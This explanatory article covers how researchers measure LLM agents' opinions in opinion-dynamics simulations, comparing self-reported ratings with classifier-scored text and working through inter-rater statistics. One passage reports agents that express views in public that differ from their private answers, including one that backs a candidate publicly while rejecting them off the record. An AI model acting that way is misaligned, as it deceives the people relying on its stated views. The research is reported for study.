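# Measuring a language model's opinions by classifying its text or by asking it for a rating

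## Two ways to put a number on a model's opinion

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. When it is asked about abortion, taxes or climate change, its answer often reads like an opinion. Some researchers measure these opinions to check models for political slant. Others use models to stand in for people in simulations of how views spread. Both groups usually get a number either by asking the model to rate its own view on a scale or by letting it write freely and having a second model turn the text into a rating. The two methods can give different numbers for the same model on the same topic.

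### One post, two routes

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) built a miniature Twitter with ten participants, all run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each participant is an *agent*, a language model prompted to act over several steps, here in the role of a described person. The description is the agent's *persona*. One persona, Maya Jackson, is a 29-year-old marketing specialist and strong Republican whose description gives her a strongly negative initial opinion of "XYZ", the theory under discussion. In this example, XYZ is the claim that global warming is real and that the climate is rapidly growing warmer.

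The agent playing Maya now reads a stranger's post about global warming. The researcher needs the agent's opinion of the theory on a five-point Likert scale, from −2 (strongly negative) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly positive).

A *self-reported rating* takes one extra question. The researcher shows the agent the statement, asks how far it agrees, allows only the five values as answers, and records the answer. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, refined this by averaging the five values, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If −1 gets 60% and −2 gets 40%, the agent's opinion is −1.4. They also kept the question out of the agent's memory so it could not affect the rest of the discussion. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used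 a simpler version in 50,000 simulated group discussions, where each simulated person gave a five-point rating with a brief explanation every round.

The other method is to classify what the agent writes. After showing the agent the post, the researcher asks for its "current honest belief" about the theory and tells it to reason step by step. The agent writes a paragraph that begins "As Maya Jackson, I". The researcher then gives this *free-text answer* to an *opinion classifier*, a separate model that rates the opinion in a text. The classifier's prompt contains the paragraph, the theory and the five options, and the classifier must answer with a single value. Chuang and colleagues used this method, with FLAN-T5-XXL as the classifier, and wrote in an appendix that its ratings were more reliable than the agents' ratings of themselves.

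A classifier identifies a text's *stance*, the position it expresses for or against a stated claim. Stance differs from tone. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, give the example of a tweet that reads "The biggest terror threat in the World is climate change". Its tone is grim, but it counts as favouring the claim that climate change is the real concern. The same tweet would count as opposing the claim that global warming is a government hoax. A rating therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which statement it applies to. Chuang and colleagues ran every topic with both a true and a false wording, so +2 means accepting the science in half of their runs and rejecting it in the other half.

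### Why a simulation needs a number at every step

The miniature Twitter belongs to a field called opinion dynamics, which studies how opinions change as people influence one another. In a typical simulation, a network of artificial people exchange views over many steps while the researcher watches whether the group converges, splits into camps or drifts to an extreme. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field, write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of person i at time t. Classical models then apply an explicit rule for updating it. A common one moves a listener part of the way towards a speaker j:

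xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α · (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

With α = 0.25, a listener at +2 who hears from a speaker at −2 moves to +1. Other models add a threshold, so that listeners ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Both the update and the threshold require subtracting one opinion from another, so the opinions have to be numbers rather than text.

Language-model agents have no such written rule. They read and write sentences, and any change from one step to the next happens inside the model. Researchers still need numbers to describe the outcome. Chuang and colleagues reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten final opinions. A group with two agents on each of the five points starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49, and a falling standard deviation shows that the agents are converging. Researchers also need a number before and after each exchange to infer the hidden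 rule from behaviour, as Brockers and colleagues did. Finally, numbers let them compare agents with older mathematical models. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compared agents' scores with those of a classical model in which people stay partly attached to their initial opinion. On nuclear energy, the classical model predicted that two political coalitions would drift gradually towards neutrality, but the agents moved there abruptly.

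In some designs, the number also affects the rest of the simulation. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), each agent returns +1 or −1 with a short public message, and its next prompt contains its own previous message and value along with either its neighbours' opinions or the population's mean. The software behind *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) looks up the agent's current belief score in a table and adds the matching sentence to its persona, for example that it strongly disagrees with the statement. A wrong number in such a design becomes a wrong instruction, and the error can spread. Chuang and colleagues kept the classifier's number out of the agents' prompts, but the paragraph about an agent's "honest belief" did enter its memory, so asking for that paragraph could still affect the agent's later responses.

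### Three things the number may stand for

Suppose the classifier returns −2 for Maya's paragraph. That score could describe the paragraph, the persona or GPT-3.5, so each needs its own term. The *expressed opinion* is the stance a competent reader finds in a text. The *assigned opinion* is the one the agent gets from its persona or the experimenter. The *model's own disposition* is the position the model tends towards across contexts when it has no assigned role.

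All three differ in one of the runs on global warming. Chuang and colleagues assigned all ten agents an opinion of −2, a strongly negative view of the theory that warming is real. After the discussion, the average expressed opinion was −1.2, which is still denial, but milder. When they questioned the same model with no persona and no discussion, its answers were on the positive side of the scale, towards the accepted science. That control consisted of ten answers to one question, which is weak evidence for a tendency "across contexts", but its direction fits what the agents did in most of the other runs.

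An agent's expressed opinion can drift from its assigned one even when nobody argues against it. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) assigned 25 agents stances spread evenly around neutral and had them write about a contested topic for ten rounds. In a control condition where each agent saw only its own earlier text, the variance in expressed opinions still fell by 44% on average. The researchers used the assigned stance only as an input and measured every later stance from the text, using a scorer that was given the topic and one text but not the persona. Recording the assigned stance as the agent's current opinion would have missed the drift.

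Which of the three matters depends on the purpose. Somebody simulating a debate mostly needs the expressed opinion, since the other agents react to it. Checking whether the model adopted a persona means comparing the expressed opinion with the assigned one. An auditor looking for political slant wants the disposition, which a persona can obscure.

In research on people, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*: a stance is generally a public statement, while an attitude is a person's private evaluation, and the two are imperfectly related. Researchers take for granted that people have private evaluations. Whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called a belief is disputed, and the three terms above do not assume an answer. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) are similarly careful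 in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models. They use a model's "values" or "attitudes" to mean systematic patterns in its responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state.

### Steady and wrong

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and validity, and Ye and colleagues apply both standards to language models. *Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are when conditions that should not matter change, such as the day or the rater. *Validity* is how well it measures what it is meant to measure.

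Suppose Maya's agent stays in role and writes a paragraph denying that the planet is warming, and the classifier scores it −2. The researcher repeats the procedure fifty times and gets −2 every time. The score is a reliable measure of the opinion the agent expressed, and a valid one if the paragraphs really do deny warming. If the researcher then publishes it as GPT-3.5's view of climate science, the score is just as reliable but no longer valid, because it mostly reflects one line in the persona. The researcher could probably expose the mistake by removing the persona and asking again, but not by repeating the same procedure.

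Self-reported ratings can fail in the same way. Brockers and colleagues asked their agents to rate each statement and its negation, for example, that Bach is or is not a greater composer than Stravinsky. Somebody who answers +2 to one version should answer −2 to the other. On some topics, agents running on DolphinMixtral, a model fine-tuned to give more varied opinions, drifted towards agreeing with whichever version they were given. A researcher who used only the first version would see a stable preference for Bach that partly reflected a tendency to agree. Among the six models, this tendency was strong in Llama-3.1-8B and near zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, while Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards disagreement.

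Wording may matter for classified text too. In the run described above, ten agents assigned to deny global warming ended at −1.2 on the theory that warming is real, so on average they were still deniers. Chuang and colleagues also ran ten committed deniers under the opposite wording, in which the theory calls warming a hoax. Those agents started at +2 and ended at −1.3, so on average they had come to accept that warming is real. Reversing the statement should only reverse the sign of the scores, but here the agents' final opinions differed too. The wording appeared in every prompt, including the ones that told agents to write posts, so the cause may be a real difference between the two discussions rather than the measurement.

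### Words or number, asked or unasked

Both methods can measure what a model claims about itself. The paragraph from Maya's agent answers the question "What is your current honest belief?", so it is a self-report, just as a rating of −1 would have been. Using a classifier only changes who chooses the rating. A post that the agent writes for other users is a different kind of evidence, because the agent expresses its stance while doing something else.

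The two methods therefore tend to differ in both *answer format* and *occasion*. The answer format is either words or a number. The occasion is either somebody asking the agent for its opinion or the agent writing for other readers. These options give four possible combinations.

| | In words | As a number or fixed option |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked for its opinion** | The belief paragraphs that Chuang and colleagues classified | The five-point ratings that Brockers and colleagues collected |
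| **Writing or acting for others** | The posts that the same agents wrote for one another | A star rating that an agent leaves while reviewing a product |

The distinctions are not perfectly sharp. Chuang and colleagues told their agents that each post should reflect their honest belief, which makes the posts somewhat closer to self-reports. Still, anyone who compares self-reported ratings with classified posts has changed both the format and the occasion, and cannot tell which change produced a gap. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), which had models react to politicians' posts, changed both when it compared multiple-choice answers with written replies and comments.

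Some studies vary the format of the model's answer but keep the situation fairly constant. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) prompted a model for a Likert rating, a confidence score and a written argument about the same conversation.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, measured opinions only by classifying text. Ten agents discussed a factual question, such as who wrote a certain novel, for 16 rounds, while three of them kept pushing a false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call that no other agent could see. A judge model labelled both these private answers and the agents' messages to the group. Once the pushing had begun, the agents gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the group in only 19.7%.

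Most of that gap comes from agents not addressing the claim in public. When an agent privately answered that a claim was false, its public message ignored the claim in 37% of cases, hedged in another 21%, and rejected it outright in just 7%. An agent has to answer a direct question, but in a group chat it can talk about something else. Agents do sometimes contradict themselves, however. In one exchange from *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent on a promotion committee publicly backed a candidate but answered "DO NOT PROMOTE" off the record. A perfect classifier would correctly give those two texts opposite ratings.

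## The 2023 simulation study that preferred a classifier

The remark that a classifier is more reliable than an agent's rating of itself comes from one sentence in an appendix to Chuang and colleagues' paper. They mainly studied whether simulated people end up agreeing with established facts. They used the classifier only as a tool for this, but nearly every result in the paper depends on it.

### From a post to a rating

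A run lasts 100 steps. At each step the software picks two of the ten agents at random. One writes a post, and the other reads it and writes the belief paragraph that FLAN-T5-XXL rates. Only the reader gets a new rating, so each agent receives about ten ratings in a run. An agent's "final opinion" is the rating of the last paragraph it wrote as a reader, which may have been many steps before the run ended.

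At step 0 there is no text to classify, so Chuang and colleagues used the opinion they had written into each persona as the starting value. An agent's first recorded change is therefore the difference between its assigned opinion and the one it expresses in text. If an agent assigned −1 reads one post and is then classified as −2, the post may have persuaded it, the model's own disposition may have come through, or the classifier may have read the paragraph as more negative than the persona's label. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers ran a control in which agents kept their personas but saw no posts, and each gave ten independent reports. The lean towards the scientific position still appeared, so persuasion can't explain all of it.

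The agents remembered earlier steps in one of two ways. With *cumulative memory*, every post and belief paragraph stayed in the agent's prompt. With *reflective memory*, the agent repeatedly condensed its experience into a few sentences. In the main runs, the researchers also told each agent that it was alone in a room and couldn't look anything up, because agents sometimes invented outside information without this instruction. Three annotators found invented information in 6 of 40 texts sampled without the instruction, including a "fascinating article" that no other agent had mentioned, and found none with it.

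The final version of the study covers 15 topics with known answers: five from science (such as the shape of the Earth), five from history (such as whether astronauts landed on the moon) and five from common sense (such as whether fire is cold). The researchers can use the known answers to see whether a group moves towards the truth, but not to check an individual rating, because an agent can be faithfully playing a person who is wrong.

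Every wording starts with "Theory XYZ", which the researchers added to keep the phrasing similar across topics. This also makes the task harder, because both the agent and the classifier have to keep track of which side of the topic the theory takes.

### What the classifier sees

FLAN-T5-XXL is an openly available Google model from 2022, trained to follow written instructions for many kinds of tasks. Chuang and colleagues chose it for its capability and because other researchers had often used it to extract ratings of sentiment or opinion. That earlier use only partly supports the choice, because the sentiment of a text can differ from the stance it takes.

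The short prompt presents the paragraph as a statement "made by a person after seeing a tweet". The classifier has to choose what this person believed about the theory right after seeing the tweet, from five options ranging from "strongly negative opinion about XYZ" to "strongly positive opinion about XYZ". The prompt contains no worked examples. It also leaves out the persona, the post and the agent's earlier paragraphs, so the classifier can't copy the assigned opinion directly from the persona.

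There is no option for a paragraph that is contradictory or off topic. The closest is 0, "neutral", which therefore covers both undecided and confused agents.

The appendix of an earlier version of the paper, which covered only the five science topics, prints this prompt with +2 labeled "strongly negative", the same as −2. The later version has the right label. It's unclear whether the classifier also received the wrong label. In the earlier version, all ten agents discussing the theory that global warming is real finished at exactly +1, while in the later version all ten finished at exactly +2. The wrong label could explain this difference, since a classifier without a proper label for strong agreement might well give +1 instead, but other differences between the two sets of runs could also be responsible.

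### The results that rest on these ratings

With cumulative memory and no further instructions, the average final opinion across the 15 topics was −1.33 for the false wordings and 0.52 for the true ones. The difference was statistically significant under both kinds of memory. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the agents drift towards accurate information whatever opinion their personas start with.

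The researchers then told the agents to have confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's views and discount the rest. The weak instruction made agents "more likely to believe" supporting information. The strong one told them to dismiss all other information completely. The ten final ratings on global warming, with cumulative memory, were as follows.

| Confirmation bias | "Warming is a hoax": mean | Standard deviation | "Warming is real": mean | Standard deviation |
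|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Weak | −1.20 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.51 |
| Strong | −0.30 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.83 |

Without the instruction the agents agree completely, and with the strong version they stay far apart. The paper describes this as fragmentation, in line with older mathematical models. But under the strong instruction the group ended close to its evenly spread starting point, which had a standard deviation of 1.49. Much of the "fragmentation" may be agents keeping the opinions in their personas, as instructed. In the last row, however, the spread grew to 1.83, which means more agents had ratings at the extremes than at the start.

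*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) summarises the study's findings as a lean towards accurate consensus, with fragmentation only when the prompt calls for confirmation bias. The "only" is a bit too strong, because when Chuang and colleagues repeated the science topics with GPT-4, the agents discussing true wordings ended with an average standard deviation of about 1 without any such prompt.

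The averages are also less symmetrical than a simple pull towards the truth would produce. If agents rate false claims at −1.33 on average, they should rate the opposite claims at about +1.33, but the actual average was 0.52. The topic-by-topic results in the earlier version suggest one reason. The average final rating was −0.6 for the true claim that it is *not* possible to predict someone's future from their palm, and −1.3 for its opposite. Taken literally, these ratings mean the agents rejected both the claim that palm reading works and the claim that it doesn't.

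The same thing happened with the other true wordings built around "not". The theory that humans and Tyrannosaurus rex did not live at the same time averaged −0.2, and the theory that humans cannot communicate with the dead averaged 0.0. With reflective memory, all three averages fell below −1. The two true wordings that weren't built around "not", on global warming and the shape of the Earth, averaged above zero with both kinds of memory.

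People easily misread sentences like "I have a negative opinion of the theory that it is not possible", and GPT-3.5, FLAN-T5-XXL or both may have done so too. Three topics are too few to settle this, and the possible mistake in the classifier's prompt adds to the uncertainty. In the later version, GPT-4 agents averaged +1.00 for the true wordings on the same science topics, which suggests that the weaker agents were at least part of the problem. Reading a few dozen of the palm-reading paragraphs would probably show which model misread the "not".

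The researchers also tested Vicuna-33B, an open chat model. With strong confirmation bias, its agents averaged +0.49 for the false wordings and +0.33 for the true ones, so they mildly agreed with both, and slightly more with the false ones. Chuang and colleagues describe the Vicuna results as consistent with their main findings, which is fair for the runs without confirmation bias, where the averages were −0.38 for the false wordings and +0.58 for the true ones, but not for the runs with strong confirmation bias.

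None of this overturns the main result. Misread negatives don't explain why ten agents all end at −2 on a hoax theory and at +2 on its opposite, and doubling the group to 20 agents gave nearly the same averages. The finer comparisons are less reliable, because a change in the average could come from the agents' opinions or from how the classifier read them.

### One sentence about self-reports

Chuang and colleagues write that they sampled agents' responses and the classifier's ratings at random, and concluded from this that the classifier's output was "more reliable than self-reported ratings of the agents' own beliefs". The appendix doesn't give the prompt they used to get the self-reported ratings, the number of responses they looked at, or how often either method was wrong.

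The researchers did report such details for the invented information, giving the number of texts, the number of annotators and the annotators' agreement. The later version also includes a check of the classifier, which matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers on 84 of 100 responses. But that check didn't include self-reported ratings, so it can't show that the classifier did better than those ratings would have.

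The only other possible sign of the self-ratings is a switch called "no_rating" in the example commands that Chuang and colleagues published with their code. It may have turned off a step in which agents rated themselves, but the instructions don't explain it.

It's also unclear what "more reliable" means here. Testing reliability in the strict sense would have required rating the same agent or the same text several times. The phrase more likely means that, when the authors read a response, the classifier's number seemed to fit it better than the agent's number did. That would be a judgement about validity, specifically about how well each number captured the *expressed* opinion. A classifier has an advantage in such a test because it rates the same text that the human readers use as their standard. An agent's own number might differ from its paragraph because the agent rated itself carelessly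 or because the paragraph left something out, and the test would count both as errors.

The sentence appears word for word in both versions of the paper, including the one with the faulty label, so the authors already preferred the classifier before they corrected the printed prompt. If the working prompt contained the same mistake, they preferred the classifier even though it had no proper label for strong agreement. That would suggest that the self-reported ratings were very poor or that they did very little sampling.

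*Beyond One-Way Influence* contains part of a proper comparison. Two people and a GPT-4.1 classifier labeled 50 arguments written by GPT-4o, which had also given itself a five-point rating for each one. GPT-4o's rating exactly matched the majority label in 66% of cases. This doesn't directly compare the two methods, because the classifier had a vote in the majority label, which was treated as the correct answer. But the paper does at least report the sample size and how often the self-ratings differed from the majority label.

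### Answers that repeat the scale

Chuang and colleagues printed five of the belief paragraphs, one for each value on the scale, all about the theory that global warming is a government hoax. Three of them contain the scale's own labels. The agent at 0 writes of "my neutral opinion about the theory XYZ", the agent at −1 of "my slightly negative opinion", and the agent at −2 says it had "a strongly negative opinion". The agents got these phrases from their personas, which state the initial belief in exactly this form. The classifier's list of options uses the same phrases, so it can rate such a paragraph correctly by matching a few words, without following the argument.

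In the paragraph at −1, the label may matter more than the argument. The agent, playing a doctoral candidate in environmental science, concludes that global warming is real and supported by extensive research. Without the words "slightly negative", the paragraph would read as a plain rejection of the hoax theory, hardly milder than the one at −2. A reader judging by the argument alone might well rate both −2.

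These echoes make the two methods less distinct. An agent that writes "slightly negative opinion about XYZ" has in effect picked an option from the five-point scale in words, so when the classifier turns that phrase into −1, the result is close to a self-reported rating. If classified ratings did look better than the agents' own numbers, that could be partly because the agents handled the labels more consistently than the digits.

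Matching phrases should work worst when an agent has changed its mind, because the paragraph may then give the old opinion in the scale's words and the new one in other words. None of the five examples is such a case. Four agents write that they are keeping their opinion, and the fifth, at −2, mentions a "revised belief" but is against the theory at both the beginning and the end. Examples of agents changing their minds would have been more informative for a study of how opinions change.

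### A paragraph that no number fits

The example printed under +2 is the strangest. The agent has just read a post by a Republican who accepts climate science. It writes that it already strongly believes what most scientists say, that the climate really is changing and that people are the cause, and it calls this scientific consensus "overwhelming". It then says that this belief aligns with its positive opinion of XYZ, the theory that global warming is a hoax, and that its confirmation bias may lead it to dismiss the Republican's view. It ends by reaffirming its belief that global warming is "not a real phenomenon but rather a government conspiracy".

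The paragraph affirms both sides. Someone could choose +2 based on the final sentences or −2 based on the sentence about the scientific consensus. Choosing +2 is defensible because the classifier's prompt is about the belief that the person ends up with. The average, 0, is the worst description of the three because nothing in the paragraph is neutral.

GPT-3.5 probably lost track of what a positive opinion about XYZ meant. It wrote a standard endorsement of climate science, then seems to have equated this with its persona's positive opinion about XYZ. Much of the rest repeats the prompt, including the agent's mentions of its confirmation bias and the limited information available in its room. A real conspiracy theorist would be unlikely to write any of this. The paragraph is evidence that the impersonation failed, but a rating of +2 hides this by making the agent look like a committed denier.

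A self-reported rating would have hidden the problem too. If the same agent had answered only "2", the researchers would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The written answer has an advantage here because someone can go back and read it, however good or bad the classifier is.

### Why the preference made sense at the time

For the models of 2023, there were decent reasons to trust the classifier more. A GPT-3.5 agent rating itself with a bare number had to recall its persona, take account of the latest post, work out the direction of the theory's wording and translate the result into a positive or negative digit, all without writing any intermediate steps. With cumulative memory, its prompt also contained around twenty earlier posts and reactions by the end of a run. FLAN-T5-XXL only had to read one paragraph and one statement and choose among five options, which is much easier and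 close to the kind of task it was trained for.

Using one classifier also let the researchers score all the agents' opinions the same way. They ran agents on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, which might each have used a five-point scale differently. A difference between GPT-4's and Vicuna's self-reported ratings could have reflected how they used the scale instead of the opinions. A shared classifier removes that problem, although it can still misread one model's style more often than another's.

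These arguments don't establish that the *classifier* made the difference. The agents wrote their paragraphs after being told to think step by step. If the researchers asked for the self-reported numbers without that instruction, they compared an answer with reasoning to an answer without it. An obvious third option was to let the agent write its paragraph and then choose its own number. The paper doesn't include the self-rating prompt, so readers can't tell whether the researchers tried this.

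GPT-3.5, Vicuna and FLAN-T5-XXL are now outdated. Whatever the study found in its sample reflects how those models handled numbers, and later models may be better at rating themselves, rating texts, or both. The sentence is best read as a sensible working note from 2023, and it is weak evidence for a general rule.

The lead author's later work doesn't follow such a rule either. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions from 2,788 people in groups of four and had agents imitate the participants. The study used a newer classifier, GPT-5-mini, to measure the stance of public posts. For private opinions, it asked both participants and agents to report a rating on a six-point scale with a written justification.

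Both measures showed the agents converging more than people do. In groups of agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of the classified posts fell by 0.18, compared with 0.08 in the human groups. The standard deviation of the self-reported ratings fell by 0.34, compared with 0.10 in the human groups. This is not a direct replication of the 2023 study, because the topics and models differ, but it makes it less likely that the earlier convergence was specific to FLAN-T5-XXL. The size of the effect did depend on the measure, however, as the agents' opinions converged almost twice as much by their own ratings as by the classification of their posts.

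## What a hand-checked random sample can show

Chuang and colleagues randomly chose 100 responses to check the classifier, and the three authors who rated them couldn't see FLAN-T5-XXL's ratings. The researchers also published the full table of results, which gives much more information than the 84% agreement rate.

### How the check works

The researcher draws texts at random, because a hand-picked set tends to contain the clear cases. Several people then rate the texts without seeing the classifier's answers, since someone who sees a −1 next to an ambiguous paragraph may accept it. In *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, three annotators reviewed labels that a model had already assigned and agreed unanimously after settling their differences. The labels may well have been good, but the same agreement among people who hadn't seen them would be stronger evidence.

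Next, the researcher measures how well the annotators agree. If they don't agree, the texts have no clear right answer for the classifier to match. Finally, the researcher compares the classifier's labels with the majority's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three annotators, because with two the comparison only shows which of them the classifier resembles more.

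Chuang and colleagues met these conditions. The main weakness is that their raters were authors, who knew what the study was about. Outsiders would have been better, although authors don't necessarily read texts differently from outsiders. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), four authors and one outsider rated a chatbot's answers, and the outsider agreed with the authors at least as well as the authors agreed with one another. A smaller weakness is that Chuang and colleagues don't explain how they handled any case where their three raters each chose a different one of the five options.

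### The published table

Each cell gives the number of responses with that combination of ratings.

| People's rating | Classifier: +2 | Classifier: +1 | Classifier: 0 | Classifier: −1 | Classifier: −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+2** | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **+1** | 3 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| **−1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| **−2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The matches on the table's diagonal add up to 83, not 84. The cells total 100, so no response is missing. Either the 84% or one of the cells is probably a mistake, but a difference of one response hardly matters. Chuang and colleagues reported the 84% and the raters' agreement with one another. The other statistics for this check are calculations from the published table.

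A different random draw of 100 responses would have given a somewhat different result. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For 83 matches out of 100, Wilson's method, which works well for proportions, gives an interval of about 74% to 89%. The classifier might therefore disagree with the majority on anywhere from one response in nine to one in four.

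Of the 17 errors, 14 are off by only one step, such as +2 instead of +1. The other three reverse the sign. The classifier chose −1 where people chose +1 in two of them, and +1 where people chose −1 in the third. One-step errors make an average less precise, but a reversed sign puts an agent on the wrong side of the issue. Three reversals in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 8%.

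People called only 13 responses in the sample neutral. The classifier agreed on 10 and rated the other three slightly negative. The interval for 10 out of 13 is about 50% to 92%, so the sample is too small to distinguish a classifier that recognises 90% of neutral texts from one that recognises half.

Chuang and colleagues also used the table to defend one of their findings. Their agents rejected false claims more firmly (−1.33 on average) than they endorsed true ones (0.52), and a classifier that rates every text too low could produce this pattern. They dismissed this explanation because they saw no systematic bias in the table, and the numbers mostly support them. Over the 100 responses, the classifier averaged −0.12 and the people −0.08, a difference of −0.04 with an interval from about −0.14 to +0.06. The classifier would have had to rate every text about 0.4 too low to explain the whole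 pattern.

However, the table can't rule out a bias limited to certain wordings. The study used 30 wordings, two for each topic, so an evenly spread sample would contain about three responses per wording. If FLAN-T5-XXL regularly misread true claims containing "not", such as the one about palm reading, those few responses would barely affect the total.

### Allowing for luck

Two raters who assign labels without reading anything will still agree sometimes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. In the table, the classifier gave +2 to 19% of the responses and people gave it to 18%. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on +2 in 0.19 × 0.18 = 3.4% of cases. Adding up the five labels gives a chance agreement of 21.9%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters actually covered:

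κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.83 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance can reverse which of two studies shows better agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge model decided whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule. They agreed 86.7% of the time, more often than in the 2023 study, but kappa was only 0.71. With two possible answers, chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* describes 0.71 as "substantial", following a common convention for naming ranges of kappa, but those names don't depend on what a study needs the labels for.

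Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between +2 and +1 the same as one between +2 and −2. Linearly weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the number of steps between the two ratings. In the 2023 table, the two ratings of a response are 0.20 steps apart on average, while randomly paired ratings would be 1.56 steps apart, so linearly weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/1.56, or about 0.87.

For the three people, Chuang and colleagues reported a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.81. Alpha follows the same logic but works with any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing:

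α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also count near misses as smaller disagreements, and the paper doesn't specify whether its alpha does. If it doesn't, the closest comparison is the ordinary kappa of 0.78, and the classifier did about as well as another person would have. If it does, the closest comparison is the weighted kappa of 0.87, and the classifier agreed with the people better than they agreed with one another.

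That second result would be less impressive than it sounds. A majority vote cancels out some of the individual raters' mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than any single rater. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* found the same pattern when it compared a judge model with averaged human scores, and explained it the same way.

A classifier's agreement with an expert should also be judged against how well experts agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge model to classify how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On one of the main labels, the judge reached a kappa of 0.52 with an expert. Two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so the distinction was probably hard to draw. If the experts had reached 0.9, the judge's 0.52 would be a poor result.

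By this standard, 0.81 is high for opinions about topics like climate change. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) collected eight crowdworker judgements on whether each opinion quoted from the news agreed that warming is a serious concern. Alpha was between 0.54 and 0.64, lowered mostly by disagreements between neighbouring labels. GPT-3.5's paragraphs may have been easier to rate because they often repeat the scale's labels. This repetition would help people as much as the classifier and raise both figures.

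### What more texts buy

For a rate p and a margin of error e, the standard formula for the number of texts is:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

*IncompeBench* used this formula to choose a sample of 385 items, which gives a margin of at most five percentage points whatever the true rate is. For a classifier that agrees with people about 83% of the time, 217 items would be enough for the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Ten paragraphs from one agent that keeps repeating itself contain less information than ten from different agents, so the intervals for simulated debates are probably somewhat too narrow.

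It takes fewer hand-checked texts to judge roughly whether a model is good enough than to measure its performance precisely. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators and applies it to 20 datasets. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, but the score that determined the result took more items to settle, especially on datasets where people often disagreed.

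The main benefit of a large sample is that the researcher can divide it up, for example by topic or model. Fadel and colleagues, whose scorer tracked agents' opinions over ten rounds of writing, checked it on 1,473 texts drawn from all their models and topics. On a seven-point scale, the scorer matched the human label exactly in 61.8% of cases and was at most one step away in 92.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.78. Its average error was close to zero overall, but it rated texts about abortion and texts by the model Qwen as more opposed than the annotator did, by 0.11 and 0.13 respectively on a scale from −1 to +1. With only 100 texts, these two biases would almost certainly have been indistinguishable from noise. The scorer also picked a more extreme label than the annotator in 391 of their 562 disagreements.

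That sample has its own weakness, because a single author labeled all of it. Labeling more texts would reduce random error but not the effect of one person's reading habits, and without a second annotator nobody can tell whether the scorer's ratings are too strong or the annotator's are unusually cautious. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a guide to using AI-generated measurements in social science, advises researchers to focus on quality by using a modest sample that they define carefully and supervise closely.

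### Rare opinions, single topics, single conditions

Chuang and colleagues would have needed about 70 neutral responses to estimate the agreement on them to within ten percentage points. Since only 13% of the responses were neutral, a plain random sample would have had to contain more than 500 responses to include that many.

*Stratified sampling* avoids this by drawing a set number of texts from each group. The texts don't have human labels yet, so researchers often group them by the classifier's labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) first drew about 50 documents per category for its validation sample and later doubled that to make its estimates more precise. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends covering every grade of the scale, borderline cases, and cases where the classifier found nothing.

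Checking only the texts that a classifier labelled neutral shows how often that label is right, but not how many neutral texts the classifier missed. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used a classifier to sort passages from platforms' terms of service into categories. An annotator checked 60 passages that the classifier had put in a category and 15 that it had not. The paper acknowledges that 15 are too few to estimate how many passages the classifier missed.

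Results from a sample stratified by label need reweighting to estimate agreement across all the texts. For example, a classifier might label 90% of texts negative and 10% neutral. A researcher checks 50 of each and finds that 45 of the negative labels and 30 of the neutral ones are correct. The raw agreement is 75%, but texts labeled neutral make up half the sample and only 10% of the full set. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

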